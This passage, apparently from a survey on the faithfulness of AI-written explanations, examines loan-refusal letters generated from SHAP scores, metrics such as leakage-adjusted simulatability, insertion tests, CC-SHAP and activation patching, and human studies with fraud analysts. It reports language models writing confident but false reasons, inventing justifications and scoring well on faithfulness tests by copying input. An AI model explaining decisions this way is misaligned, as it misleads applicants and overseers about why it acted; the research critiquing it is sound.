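The scores add up to +0.35, so the model's estimate is 0.55 and the bank refuses the loan. The negative score for savings looks odd, but perhaps many past borrowers with no recorded savings kept their money at another bank and repaid on time.

To keep letters short, the bank gives the language model only the three largest scores, ignoring their signs when it ranks them. The language model writes, "We refused your application mainly because you have no savings on record and have lived at your address for only eight months." Both facts about the applicant are right, but the sign is wrong for savings, which lowered the estimate. The order is also wrong, because savings comes first but had the smallest of the three scores. The letter leaves out the size of the loan, which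 mattered most.

A corrected letter would say that the size of the loan counted most against her, followed by her short time at her address, and that having no recorded savings counted slightly in her favour. The letter would match everything the language model received but omit her postcode, because the bank had already removed that score from the table. The three remaining scores make up 78% of the total, again ignoring signs. Even this letter wouldn't help her find out whether she has grounds to object to the use of postcodes.

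Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often such mistakes happen. They had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education, using the three largest SHAP scores for each decision. The language models copied at least 90% of the values correctly on every dataset. They did worse on signs, with accuracy from 71.2% for GPT-4o mini to 98.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy on order ranged from 72.5% to 92.4%.

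In 86% of the sign errors, the text presented a factor that favoured the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors "plausible falsehoods". In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases because it associated more experience with stability. Sometimes all three of the largest scores favoured the person, so the prompt seemed to contain no reason for the decision. Two of the language models then produced letters with an invented reason, such as past challenges for students who had never failed a class. Such errors can make a letter more convincing. Most people would expect a lack of savings to count against an applicant, for example, so they would tend to believe a letter that wrongly gave it as a reason.

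The cheaper language models made most of the mistakes, and Van den Bulck and colleagues expect faithfulness to keep improving. But a bank that wants to keep applicants' data on its own computers may have to use a small model. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a small model, with 2.7 billion weights, the scores for an applicant who wanted to borrow $92,000, a full year's income. The loan amount had by far the largest score, but the model's explanation left it out and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to use the money for a venture, all of which had lowered the predicted risk. This single case doesn't show how often the system fails, but the error occurred even though the prompt limited the model to computed scores and instructed it not to make inferences of its own.

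Examples of good writing can make explanations less accurate. When Zytek and colleagues gave GPT-4o no examples, its texts got 4.0 out of 4 for accuracy and 2.5 for matching the desired style. With five handwritten examples in the prompt, style rose to 3.6 and accuracy fell to 3.1. Part of the fall may be due to errors by the grader, also GPT-4o, which sometimes marked correct texts as wrong. It also could not check comparisons such as "the larger file size", which people had used in their examples but the scores don't support. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) likewise found that Explingo's texts follow the examples very closely.

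Software can catch many of these mistakes by checking the text against the scores. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), a language model extracted the order, sign and value of each feature from each generated text. A simple program compared these with the SHAP table, and the writing model received a list of errors to fix. With the best combination of design and language model, three rounds of correction reduced the number of unfaithful texts by 90%.

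### What the prose inherits from the scores

This kind of check assumes that the scores are faithful to the target model, as He and Martens acknowledge. If a score is wrong, a sentence that reports it accurately will misdescribe the model, and the loop will revise any correct description to match the score.

The scores may be unreliable. Pratama and Tseng explained the same credit model with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple model to the target model's behaviour on slightly altered inputs. The two methods agreed on eight of the ten most important features but disagreed about their order, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. At most one method can be right about which feature mattered most, but a language model could write a confident letter based on either ranking.

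A more direct test is to change something inside a model and see whether the effect matches its score. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features of a language model's internal activity. The correlation between the size of the scores and the size of the effects was 0.26 in one set-up and 0.28 in another. For direction, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. The figures don't apply to credit models, because these features are very different from the fields of a loan application. But they show that scores can be somewhat informative about how much a feature matters and uninformative about the direction of its effect. This is relevant to refusal letters because nearly every sentence in them claims a direction.

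Even correct scores leave things out. Sun notes that a separate score for each word can't capture an effect that depends on several words together. Pratama and Tseng found that their model relied heavily on a "loan grade" that already reflected the applicant's past defaults, so the separate field for past defaults received a very low score. A letter based on these scores would cite the grade but not the defaults behind it.

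The wording can add a further error. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) warns that prose written directly from attribution scores may present attribution as cause. The applicant's score of +0.13 for time at her address doesn't mean she will get the loan if she waits two years, but a fluent sentence can easily give that impression.

### The target model's internal state

Attribution scores summarise the target model from outside. An explainer can also receive part of the model's computation, which lets it distinguish between models that behave alike but work differently. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried this with a driving controller, a network that takes images from a car's dashboard camera and predicts how the car should accelerate and turn. The controller's attention component divides each image into regions and gives each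 a weight. Regions with more weight can have more influence on the prediction.

The researchers compared three explainers, all of which received the controller's predictions. The strongly tied one uses the controller's attention weights directly, so it works from exactly the same view of the road. The weakly tied one computes its own weights but pays a penalty when they differ from the controller's. If the controller gives region *i* the weight *aᵢ* and the explainer gives it *bᵢ*, the penalty for each image is proportional to

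Σᵢ *aᵢ* (log *aᵢ* − log *bᵢ*)

The penalty is zero when the two sets of weights match and large when the explainer gives little weight to a region that the controller weighted heavily. The untied explainer also computes its own weights but is trained without the penalty. Kim and colleagues call its output "rationalization" and the output of the tied versions "introspective explanation".

The researchers used 6,984 videos of people driving, 5,588 of them for training. Paid workers watched the videos, imagined that they were driving instructors, and wrote down what the driver did and why. The researchers compared the explainers' reasons with the workers' using a variant of CIDEr. They also had three judges assess the reasons for each of 250 clips, and counted a reason as correct if at least two approved it. Some of the tied explainers worked with a controller that the researchers had trained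 to focus on fewer regions.

| Explainer | Match with workers' reasons, ordinary controller | Match, focused controller | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | 61.99 | Not tested | 64.0% |
| Strongly tied | 62.24 | 66.09 | 62.4% |
| Weakly tied | 64.19 | 69.52 | 66.0% |

Tying seems to help, but less than the highest figures suggest. The 7.5-point gain for weak tying includes the effect of a more focused controller. With the ordinary controller, weak tying gained 2.2 points and strong tying 0.25. The judges saw tied explainers that used the focused controller, and found five more correct clips out of 250 for weak tying and four fewer for strong tying. These differences are too small to establish which version people would prefer.

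None of these figures measures whether the explanations are true of the controller. The workers explained what human drivers did and never saw the controller's predictions or attention. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons they trained on are rationalizations and that people cannot supply the controller's real reasons. They describe the better match as a gain in plausibility.

One of their examples is closer to evidence of faithfulness. The controller attended to the vehicle ahead, and the tied explainers described the car in front as moving slowly. The untied explainer missed that vehicle and described the car as turning right. The tie made the text agree with what the controller attended to in this case, but one example can't show how often this happens.

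Attention is also an imperfect guide to the decision. Earlier work on the same kind of controller tested which heavily weighted regions affected its output and discarded the rest, which removed about 60% of the highlighted area. Kim and colleagues did not use this filter, and they warn that unfiltered regions may have no causal effect. Even when a region does affect the output, if it contains both a red light and a pedestrian, the weights don't show which of them made the controller brake, so the explainer has to supply the reason based on what the workers usually wrote.

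Later explainers receive more of the internal state. CAuSE uses a classifier's hidden state, and natural language autoencoders put activations into words.

### When the explainer ignores what it is given

Access to the target model makes a faithful explanation possible, but the explainer still has to use what it receives. Suppose the bank adds a record of the target model's activations, *h*, to the explainer's inputs and keeps training the explainer on officers' letters.

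The officers wrote their letters without seeing *h*, and the application *x* determines *h* as long as the target model stays the same. So a capable enough explainer could, in principle, predict the officers' words from *x* alone and reach the same loss as one that also uses *h*.

In practice, *h* may help because the target model has already extracted useful information from the input. The bird explainer, for example, received each photograph as 8,192 numbers from the target model's second-to-last layer. These numbers were part of the model's internal state, but nothing in the explainer's training rewarded it for explaining how the model used them, and they served only as a detailed encoding of the bird. The driving explainers may have benefited in a similar way. The controller learned from human driving, so its attention probably falls on many of the things the workers mentioned, such as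 traffic lights and the car ahead. An explainer could use that attention as a hint about what people would say.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) studies a system that answers questions about images and then explains its answers. The part that generates the reason receives features from the part that answers, but it also receives the question and the predicted answer, so it can write a convincing reason from those two alone. Ambsdorf removed these redundant inputs step by step, expecting the explainer to rely more on the features. To check, he estimated which parts of the input mattered for the answer and which mattered for the reason, and measured how similar the two sets were.

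On a version of e-SNLI that uses images, the similarity increased for words, as expected, but not for images. On VQA-X, a collection of questions about images, the expected increase did not appear for either. Removing the shortcuts may help, but it did not reliably make the reasons depend on the same evidence as the answers.

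## Testing whether a reason is true of the model

Ambsdorf had to estimate what his system's answers depended on, because nobody has a record of a neural network's reasons. The bank can compare its explainer's letters with officers' letters, but it has no record of the target model's true reasons either.

Scoring explanations by their similarity to people's reasons can reward false explanations. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which the correct answer is A and the model answers B. An explanation that argues for A will share more words with a person's reason, and so score higher, than one that argues for the model's answer.

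Researchers therefore use proxies. They work out what ought to happen if an explanation is faithful and check whether it does. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind such tests:

- Two models that make the same decisions reason in the same way. An explanation that would lead to different decisions is then unfaithful.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly each time, so its explanations should be similar too.
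- Each part of the input makes its own separate contribution. Deleting a part that the explanation calls important should then change the decision.

None of these assumptions always holds. Two bank models can refuse the same people for different reasons, and the effect of one word often depends on the others. Even when the assumptions are reasonable, a few counterexamples can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but confirming that it is faithful would require testing a huge number of inputs.

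### Predicting the decision from the reason

If a reason is true of a model, knowing it should make the model easier to predict. To measure simulatability, researchers have a person or another model predict the target model's output twice, first from the input alone and then with the explanation added. The explanations' score is the rise in accuracy.

An explanation can make a model's decision easier to predict simply by giving the decision away. For example, "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria" makes the refusal perfectly predictable but doesn't explain it. This is a serious problem for e-SNLI, whose reasons nearly always reveal the label.

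Hase and colleagues call this leakage, and they adjust for it with a third prediction, from the explanation alone. If the observer gets the model's output right that way, the explanation counts as leaking. For explanation *i*, let *dᵢ* be 1 if the observer is right only with the explanation, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 if the explanation makes no difference. With *n*₁ leaking explanations and *n*₀ others, the leakage-adjusted score is

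LAS₁ = (1/*n*₁) Σ *dᵢ* over the leaking explanations

LAS₀ = (1/*n*₀) Σ *dᵢ* over the others

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose the bank tests 1,000 letters, of which 80% leak.

| Letters | Number | Observer right without letter | Observer right with letter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 800 | 608 (76%) | 768 (96%) | +20 points |
| Not leaking | 200 | 130 (65%) | 120 (60%) | −5 points |
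| All | 1,000 | 738 (73.8%) | 888 (88.8%) | +15 points |

The raw gain is 15 points. The adjusted score gives both groups equal weight, so it is (20 − 5)/2 = 7.5 points. Half of the apparent benefit came from the large number of leaking letters.

The adjusted score is still positive, although the letters that did not give the answer away made the observer's predictions worse. The adjustment limits but does not remove the influence of leaking explanations, so the two halves of the score are more informative than their average. A good explanation can also leak. "Your debts are four times your income" gives away a refusal because it is a clear reason for one. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of people's own reasons in e-SNLI leak, so the remaining 3% determine half of the score.

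Their observer was T5, a language model they trained to predict the target model's outputs. During training they randomly hid either the input or the explanation, so that one observer could make all three predictions. They then compared several ways of generating explanations. In one system, the same network predicted the label and wrote the reason. When it wrote reasons without receiving its predicted label, it scored −15.8 points on e-SNLI. A version that received the label scored 4.3, about the same as people's reasons, though with a margin of error of about 4 points. The two versions' reasons overlapped with people's reasons almost equally (BLEU scores of 19.5 and 19.4), so word overlap did not reveal which explanations misled the observer and which helped it.

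Three of the researchers also acted as the observer on 600 examples. Their judgements of which explanations leaked the answer correlated with T5's at 0.53, but their results for how much each explanation helped correlated at only 0.29. A trained model is therefore a rough substitute for a human observer. Paid raters' marks could not replace either one, because they did not track how much an explanation helped with prediction. The best predictor of a high mark was whether the explanation gave the answer away.

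A deeper limitation of simulatability as a test of truth is that a false reason can help an observer predict the model's decision as well as the true one would. For example, the applicant was refused because of her postcode, but her letter gave her debts as the reason. An observer who reads that she has large debts would predict a refusal and be right.

A harder version of the test would catch this. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on counterfactual simulatability, in which people use an explanation to predict the model's output on a modified input. An observer who believes the letter would expect the model to refuse the same applicant at a different address. If the model then grants the loan, the letter has led to a wrong prediction. The test only works here if someone thinks to change the address.

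### Changing a word and reading the new reason

Researchers can also create a reason by adding something to the input. If an added word changes the decision, a faithful explanation of the new decision should mention that word.

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained a network to find words that change a model's prediction when inserted into its input. The network learned to fill gaps of one to three words to fit a given label. The researchers then gave it an input and a label that the target model had not chosen, and it proposed words to insert. They tried four candidates at each of four positions, and separately tried random adjectives and adverbs. Whenever the model's prediction changed, they checked whether its new explanation included the inserted words.

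In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with an orchestra, and the second mentions "a tall person in a suit". The model predicted "neutral", with the explanation that not all men are tall. Adding "blue" before "suit" changed the prediction to "contradiction", but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the color.

On e-SNLI, inserting words could change the worst-performing system's prediction in 67% of cases. The explanation failed to mention the inserted words in 55% of those, or 37% of the whole test set. The highest totals on two other datasets were 52% for ComVE, which asks which of two sentences defies common sense, and 59% for CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. A manual check of 800 cases found no explanations that paraphrased the inserted words.

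These percentages depend on how hard the researchers search, so they don't estimate how many explanations are false. For the same e-SNLI system, random insertions exposed 20% of cases, the trained editor exposed 27%, and the two together exposed 37%. An inserted word may also make the model rely on another part of the input, and an explanation that cites that part could then be right. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but did not check.

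The researchers also built new inputs from the explanations. If the stated reasons were sufficient for the decision, the model should make the same decision given only those reasons. In one case, the model labelled a pair of sentences "neutral", with the explanation "people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". Given "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as the pair, it predicted "entailment". This test flagged at most 9.7% of e-SNLI explanations but up to 40.3% of those for ComVE. It only works on explanations that software can turn back into inputs. The researchers could do this for fewer than half of the e-SNLI cases and had no method for CoS-E.

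*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that an explainer can always pass the insertion test by copying the whole input, because the copy includes the inserted word. Suppose the bank tries ten insertions, and five change the decision. One explainer copies the whole application into every letter. Another mentions four of the five words that mattered and one of the five that did not.

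| Explainer | Words that mattered, mentioned | Other words, mentioned | Failures on the insertion test | Correlation between mattering and being mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everything | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0% | None to measure |
| Selects | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.6 |

The explainer that copies everything scores better on the insertion test, even though its letters contain no information about which words mattered. The correlation is better for the explainer that selects.

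Siegel and colleagues base their test on this correlation. They also replace the yes-or-no question of whether the decision changed with the size of the change. If *P*(*k*) and *Q*(*k*) are the probabilities that the model gives to label *k* before and after the insertion, the size is the total variation distance

TVD = ½ Σₖ |*P*(*k*) − *Q*(*k*)|

With two possible decisions, a word that raises the probability of refusal from 49% to 51% has a distance of 0.02, and one that raises it from 1% to 49% has a distance of 0.48. Under the older test, only the first word counts as important, because only it flips the decision. The new score is the correlation, across many insertions, between the distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A score of 0 means that explanations are no more likely to mention important words than unimportant ones.

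They tried both tests on versions of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, after showing it 20 examples of answers with people's reasons. These are the results for the largest version when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Collection | Unfaithful on the insertion test | Correlational score |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA, another set of everyday questions, looks best on the insertion test and worst on the correlational one. Its explanations are often long and repeat much of the question, because the people who wrote the example explanations had to justify the right answer and refute the wrong ones. How explainers learn to write can therefore affect their faithfulness scores as much as anything about the model.

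The correlational test still checks only whether a word appears in the text, not what the explanation claims about it. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that an illogical explanation can score well if it includes the right words. A refusal letter that mentions an applicant's savings would get credit even if it got the direction of their effect wrong, an error that Van den Bulck and colleagues often found. The test can also give too little credit, because the software may miss a synonym that a reader would recognise.

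### Comparing the causes of the decision and the text

Researchers can also ignore the explanation's wording and compare what influenced the decision with what influenced the explanation. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) does this for language models that explain their own answers, using a measure called CC-SHAP.

CC-SHAP first uses SHAP to score how much each input word contributed to the answer, and divides each score by the sum of the scores' absolute values so that they are comparable. It then scores the input words in the same way for each word of the explanation and averages the results to get each input word's contribution to the whole explanation. The CC-SHAP score is the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions. It is 1 when the contributions have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated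 and −1 when they are opposite.

Suppose a model reads three facts about an applicant, decides, and writes a letter.

| Fact | Share in the decision | Share in letter A | Share in letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of loan | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Time at address | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Savings | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

Letter A scores 0.98 and letter B scores 0.20. B's low score means that savings affected the letter far more than they affected the decision.

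CC-SHAP does not take account of what a letter claims. Suppose a model rejects applicants from certain postcodes and writes "your debts are too high" in their letters. The decision and the letter both depend on the postcode, so CC-SHAP is high even though the letter is false. CC-SHAP also inherits any errors in the SHAP scores.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing faithfulness tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Self-consistency means that a model's answers and explanations fit together. They consider it necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model may produce its answer and its explanation through different internal processes that happen to agree. When a separate model writes the explanation, the two processes are always different.

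Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, look further inside the model with activation patching, a technique that copies activations from one run of a network into another. One of their examples describes girls in a room with blue curtains and asks whether one can infer that the curtains are red. The measurement has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original text and record its activations and the probability of its answer, "no".
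2. Replace "blue" with "red", which should make "yes" the right answer, and run the model again.
3. Repeat the altered run, but at one word position and one layer put back the activation from the original run. Record how far the probability of "no" recovers.
4. Do this for every position and layer, then repeat the whole procedure for the explanation.

If the probability of "no" is 0.9 in the original run, 0.2 in the altered run and 0.6 after the patch, the patched activation has an effect of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The score is again a cosine similarity, here between the table of effects for the answer and the table for the explanation. This score reflects where in the network the answer and explanation were formed, as well as which words they depended on.

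Yeo and colleagues prefer patching to SHAP because SHAP deletes words, which runs the model on unnatural text. They compared the methods on pairs of sentences in ComVE that differ by a few words. When the model read the sensible sentence of a pair, SHAP gave the differing words more weight than the rest in only 12% of cases, compared with nearly 95% for patching. The comparison favours patching, though, because patching starts by changing exactly those words and then measures the effect of undoing the change.

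Patching also takes many runs of the model, 2,000 for a text with 50 positions and a network with 40 layers. The replacement text must be as long as the original in the units the model reads, and the method gives no information about positions before the first changed word. Like CC-SHAP, it compares influences without checking the claims in the explanation.

### Which tests suit a separate explainer

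Most recent tests were designed for language models that explain themselves, and some of them cannot be transferred to a separate explainer.

| Test | Works with a separate explainer? |
|---|---|
| Simulatability | Yes, because the observer needs only the inputs, the explanations and the target model's outputs |
| Inserted words, including the correlational version | Yes, if researchers can run both models on the changed input |
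| CC-SHAP | In an adapted form, if both models read the same input |
| Activation patching | Not layer by layer, because two different networks' layers do not correspond |
| Altering a chain of thought | No, because the decision comes before the explanation |

Ambsdorf's comparison of input scores was one such adaptation. CAuSE, which explains a separate classifier using that classifier's hidden state, has its own metric.

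The last row of the table covers a large group of tests in which researchers cut a chain of thought short, reword it, replace it with dots or insert a mistake into it, and then check whether the model's answer changes. If the model needed the reasoning, inserting a mistake should change the answer and rewording should not.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) shows why these tests need an alteration. A model writes an intermediate result, such as a completed checklist, and a fixed rule determines which decision the checklist implies. A weak score counts how often the model's decision matches its checklist, but the model could score well by deciding directly from the input and filling in a checklist that agrees. The stronger score also requires the decision to match the checklist after researchers alter it.

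*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) applies the same idea inside the network. It identifies internal concepts that are active both when a model answers directly and when it writes a chain of thought, then removes them and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. A large fall is evidence that the shared concepts helped cause the answer. This is better evidence than overlap alone, but the method again needs the same network to produce both the answer and the chain of thought.

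### Whether the tests agree

If all these tests measured faithfulness, they should give similar results. Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests and CC-SHAP on 11 language models and five tasks, using 100 examples per task. For one version of Llama 2 on e-SNLI, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test.

The results for GPT-2, the weakest model they tried, suggest why. On e-SNLI it passed two tests 100% of the time and three others 0% of the time. It hardly ever changed its answer, whatever the researchers did to the text. Some tests count an unchanged answer as a sign of faithfulness and others as a sign of unfaithfulness, so GPT-2's scores had little to do with its explanations.

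Yeo and colleagues raise the same objection to their own use of the insertion test. They counted an explanation as faithful by default if no insertion changed the decision, which happened in 10% to 70% of cases for models trained to follow instructions. A model whose decisions don't change when odd adjectives are inserted therefore scores well on faithfulness regardless of its explanations. Their results for Google's Gemma 2 models also show how little the measures agree. In the scores below, 100 is best. The "chat" versions had extra training in following instructions, and sizes are in billions of weights.

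| Task and model | Insertion test | CC-SHAP | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E, 9B chat | 57 | 89 | 39 |
| CoS-E, 27B chat | 59 | 15 | 37 |
| ComVE, 2B base | 17 | 82 | −6 |
| ComVE, 2B chat | 28 | 98 | 44 |
| ComVE, 27B chat | 81 | 76 | 51 |

Yeo and colleagues take the higher activation patching scores of chat models as evidence that instruction training makes explanations more faithful, and they report a tentative correlation with plausibility, but another measure would often have ranked the same models differently. Between the 9B and 27B chat models on CoS-E, for example, CC-SHAP falls by 74 points while the other two measures barely change. For the smallest base model on ComVE, CC-SHAP is high and the activation patching score is slightly negative.

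Combining measures into a single number hides such conflicts. Shailya and colleagues describe a medical explanation that scores 0.87 for plausibility, 0.47 for faithfulness and 0.61 overall. The overall score alone doesn't show that faithfulness was the weak part.

When the tests disagree, they cannot all be good measures of the same thing, but this does not show which of them is wrong. To find out, researchers need to run the tests on explanations that they already know to be true or false of a model.

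### Checking the tests against known reasons

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created such explanations by changing the facts that models rely on. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they made one version of a model treat her as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both versions should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then true of the first version and false of the second, so a good metric should score it higher for the first.

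The researchers measured how often a metric ranked the true explanation above the false one, where guessing would give 0.5. They tested seven metrics on two fairly small language models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, with questions about facts, analogies, counting objects and multi-step reasoning. In the main experiments, they changed a model's beliefs by putting the new fact in its prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves so that each one stated the planted reason.

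| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Several steps, Qwen | Several steps, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.475 | 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Inserted words | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Chain of thought replaced with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Chain of thought reworded | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.510 | 0.535 |

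No metric beat guessing on every task with both models. Rewording was the most reliable, significantly better than chance in five of eight measurements, but usually by a small margin. Replacing the reasoning with dots worked well for Qwen on factual questions, but for Gemma it usually gave the false explanation the better score. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that damaged text can make a model less certain of its answer for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

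The scores for simulatability and inserted words are near zero, far worse than guessing, probably because of ties. Both metrics give only a few possible scores for each explanation, and a tie between the true and false explanations counts as a failure. When the researchers changed the dots test from a graded score to a yes-or-no one, its result for Qwen on factual questions fell from 0.824 to 0.008. The near-zero scores therefore show that these metrics can rarely separate two explanations of a single decision, not that they score false explanations higher or are useless for comparing systems over thousands of cases.

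No metric was significantly better than chance on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. That set contained only 200 examples, so a metric had to be right about 57% of the time to reach significance, and one that was only slightly better than chance could have fallen short.

The check also depends on whether the altered models actually acquired the planted beliefs. Zaman and Srivastava tested this by measuring which explanation each model assigned a higher probability. It was nearly always the supposedly true one on factual questions, but less than half the time on analogies. CC-SHAP's best result for explanations written after the answer, 0.898 with Gemma, came from the analogies, so it may not mean much. The results were similar when the researchers altered Qwen's weights instead of its prompt, and they did not consistently improve with larger versions of Qwen. Sun has since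 proposed another framework for checking metrics, but it covers only chains of thought.

The same design could test a separate explainer. The bank could train one target model to refuse applicants because of their debts and another to refuse them because of their postcodes, then compare the explainer's letters to applicants whom both models refuse. If the explainer receives attribution scores or activations, the letters would show whether it uses that information to tell the two models apart.

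## Testing whether a reason helps people

Most of those tests involve no human readers, so they can't show whether an explanation is useful. Many studies that do involve readers only collect opinions, as the Frogger studies did. Participants report how satisfied they are, how much they trust the model or which explanation they prefer. Their answers don't show whether the explanation helps them predict the model, catch its errors, make better decisions or get an outcome changed.

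Opinions and performance can even move in opposite directions. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), 136 people checked answers that an AI had supposedly given to questions about short texts. One text said that Genghis Khan received the title Khagan only after his death. When asked which title he was given posthumously, the model answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty".

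Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and could earn a £0.50 bonus by getting all eight right. Depending on their group, they saw highlighted words in the text, a written explanation, or only the answer. For one group, ChatGPT wrote the explanations. It received the text, the question and the answer, but no other information about the target model, and was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

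People accepted 261 of the AI's 544 wrong answers and rejected 29 of its 544 right ones. Those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.38), as did those who were more satisfied with the explanations (−0.25) or found them more helpful (−0.26). The group that did best, judging 81% of answers correctly, saw highlights computed with a method called integrated gradients, which people rated as less helpful than highlights made by humans. Pafla and colleagues suspect that the unconvincing highlights made people check more carefully.

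The comparison between groups is weaker evidence. On the questions used for written explanations, people judged 72.5% of answers correctly with no explanation, 67.5% with ChatGPT's explanations and 76.7% with explanations by other people. With about 15 people per group, none of these differences was statistically significant. The negative correlation with trust is partly due to the design, because distrust helps when half the answers are wrong.

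### What a sound study needs

Whether an explanation seems to help can depend on how often the model is wrong. Suppose loan officers review 1,000 of the bank model's decisions, and 800 of them are right. The letters make the officers 10 percentage points more likely to accept any decision, right or wrong.

| | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions rejected | Handled properly |
|---|---|---|---|
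| Without letters | 560 of 800 (70%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 680 (68%) |
| With letters | 640 of 800 (80%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 740 (74%) |

The total improves by 6 points, although the officers are no better at telling right decisions from wrong ones and let through 20 more mistakes. In general, if the model is right in a share *q* of cases and an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong decisions alike by *d*, the share of cases handled properly changes by *d*(2*q* − 1). This is a gain whenever the model is right more than half the time. A study therefore has to include cases where the model is wrong and report them separately.

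A test of whether explanations help people also needs a condition in which people see the model's decision without an explanation. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) criticise a study in which five anaesthetists used a model's predictions together with explanations. The anaesthetists did better than they had unaided, but the predictions alone may have caused the whole improvement.

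If a model is much more accurate than the people using it, almost anything that makes them agree with it will raise their score. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) cites a study of fake hotel reviews in which people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help from a model that gave explanations. The model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so leaving the people out would have produced the most accurate decisions.

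Finally, a test should use tasks, readers and stakes like those the explanations are meant for. Amarasinghe and colleagues ask for real data, professionals who do the job, and the measure of success that their employer uses. Choosing that measure can be difficult. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two identical loan applications on which a model gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so a study that grades by outcome would count following the advice as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They propose judging the choice by whether the model could be expected to do better than the person when the decision was made.

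### Fraud analysts

Amarasinghe and colleagues tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's model gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves most purchases with low scores and declines most with high scores, and analysts review those in between. For each purchase, an analyst could approve it, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

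The researchers measured mistakes by their cost to the retailer. Blocking a legitimate $100 purchase counted as an $80 loss, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing $300 in future purchases. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase counted as a $300 loss, because it also attracts more fraud and penalties from card companies. They divided the total loss by the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in.

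The explanations listed the six features with the largest attribution scores, coloured green or red to show the direction of their effect. Three types of explanation came from established methods. As a placebo, the researchers also tried randomly chosen features and irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each condition.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
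|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
| With TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% |
| With LIME explanation | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% |

The risk score made the analysts much faster. Adding an explanation didn't significantly change the revenue lost, and two of the three methods slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per decision. Yet analysts said they were sure of their decision at least 10 percentage points more often with these explanations than with the score alone. They rated the random and irrelevant explanations much lower than the others, but their decisions were about as good with either kind.

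The study had only three analysts, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order. The placebos came last, when the analysts may already have learned to ignore explanations. Still, an earlier study with the same analysts shows how much the design matters. It used a sample in which half the purchases were fraudulent, instead of the real 15%, and measured plain accuracy. It concluded that explanations helped.

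Amarasinghe and colleagues tested lists of features rather than sentences, so their result applies only indirectly to written reasons. It is most relevant to systems like Explingo, which turn such lists into prose.

### People and models together

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations with a model that was about as accurate as the people using it. They looked for complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either does alone. They recruited 1,626 people online and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). People earned more for correct answers, with extra bonuses for high scores. On the reviews, nobody could reach those bonuses just by copying the model.

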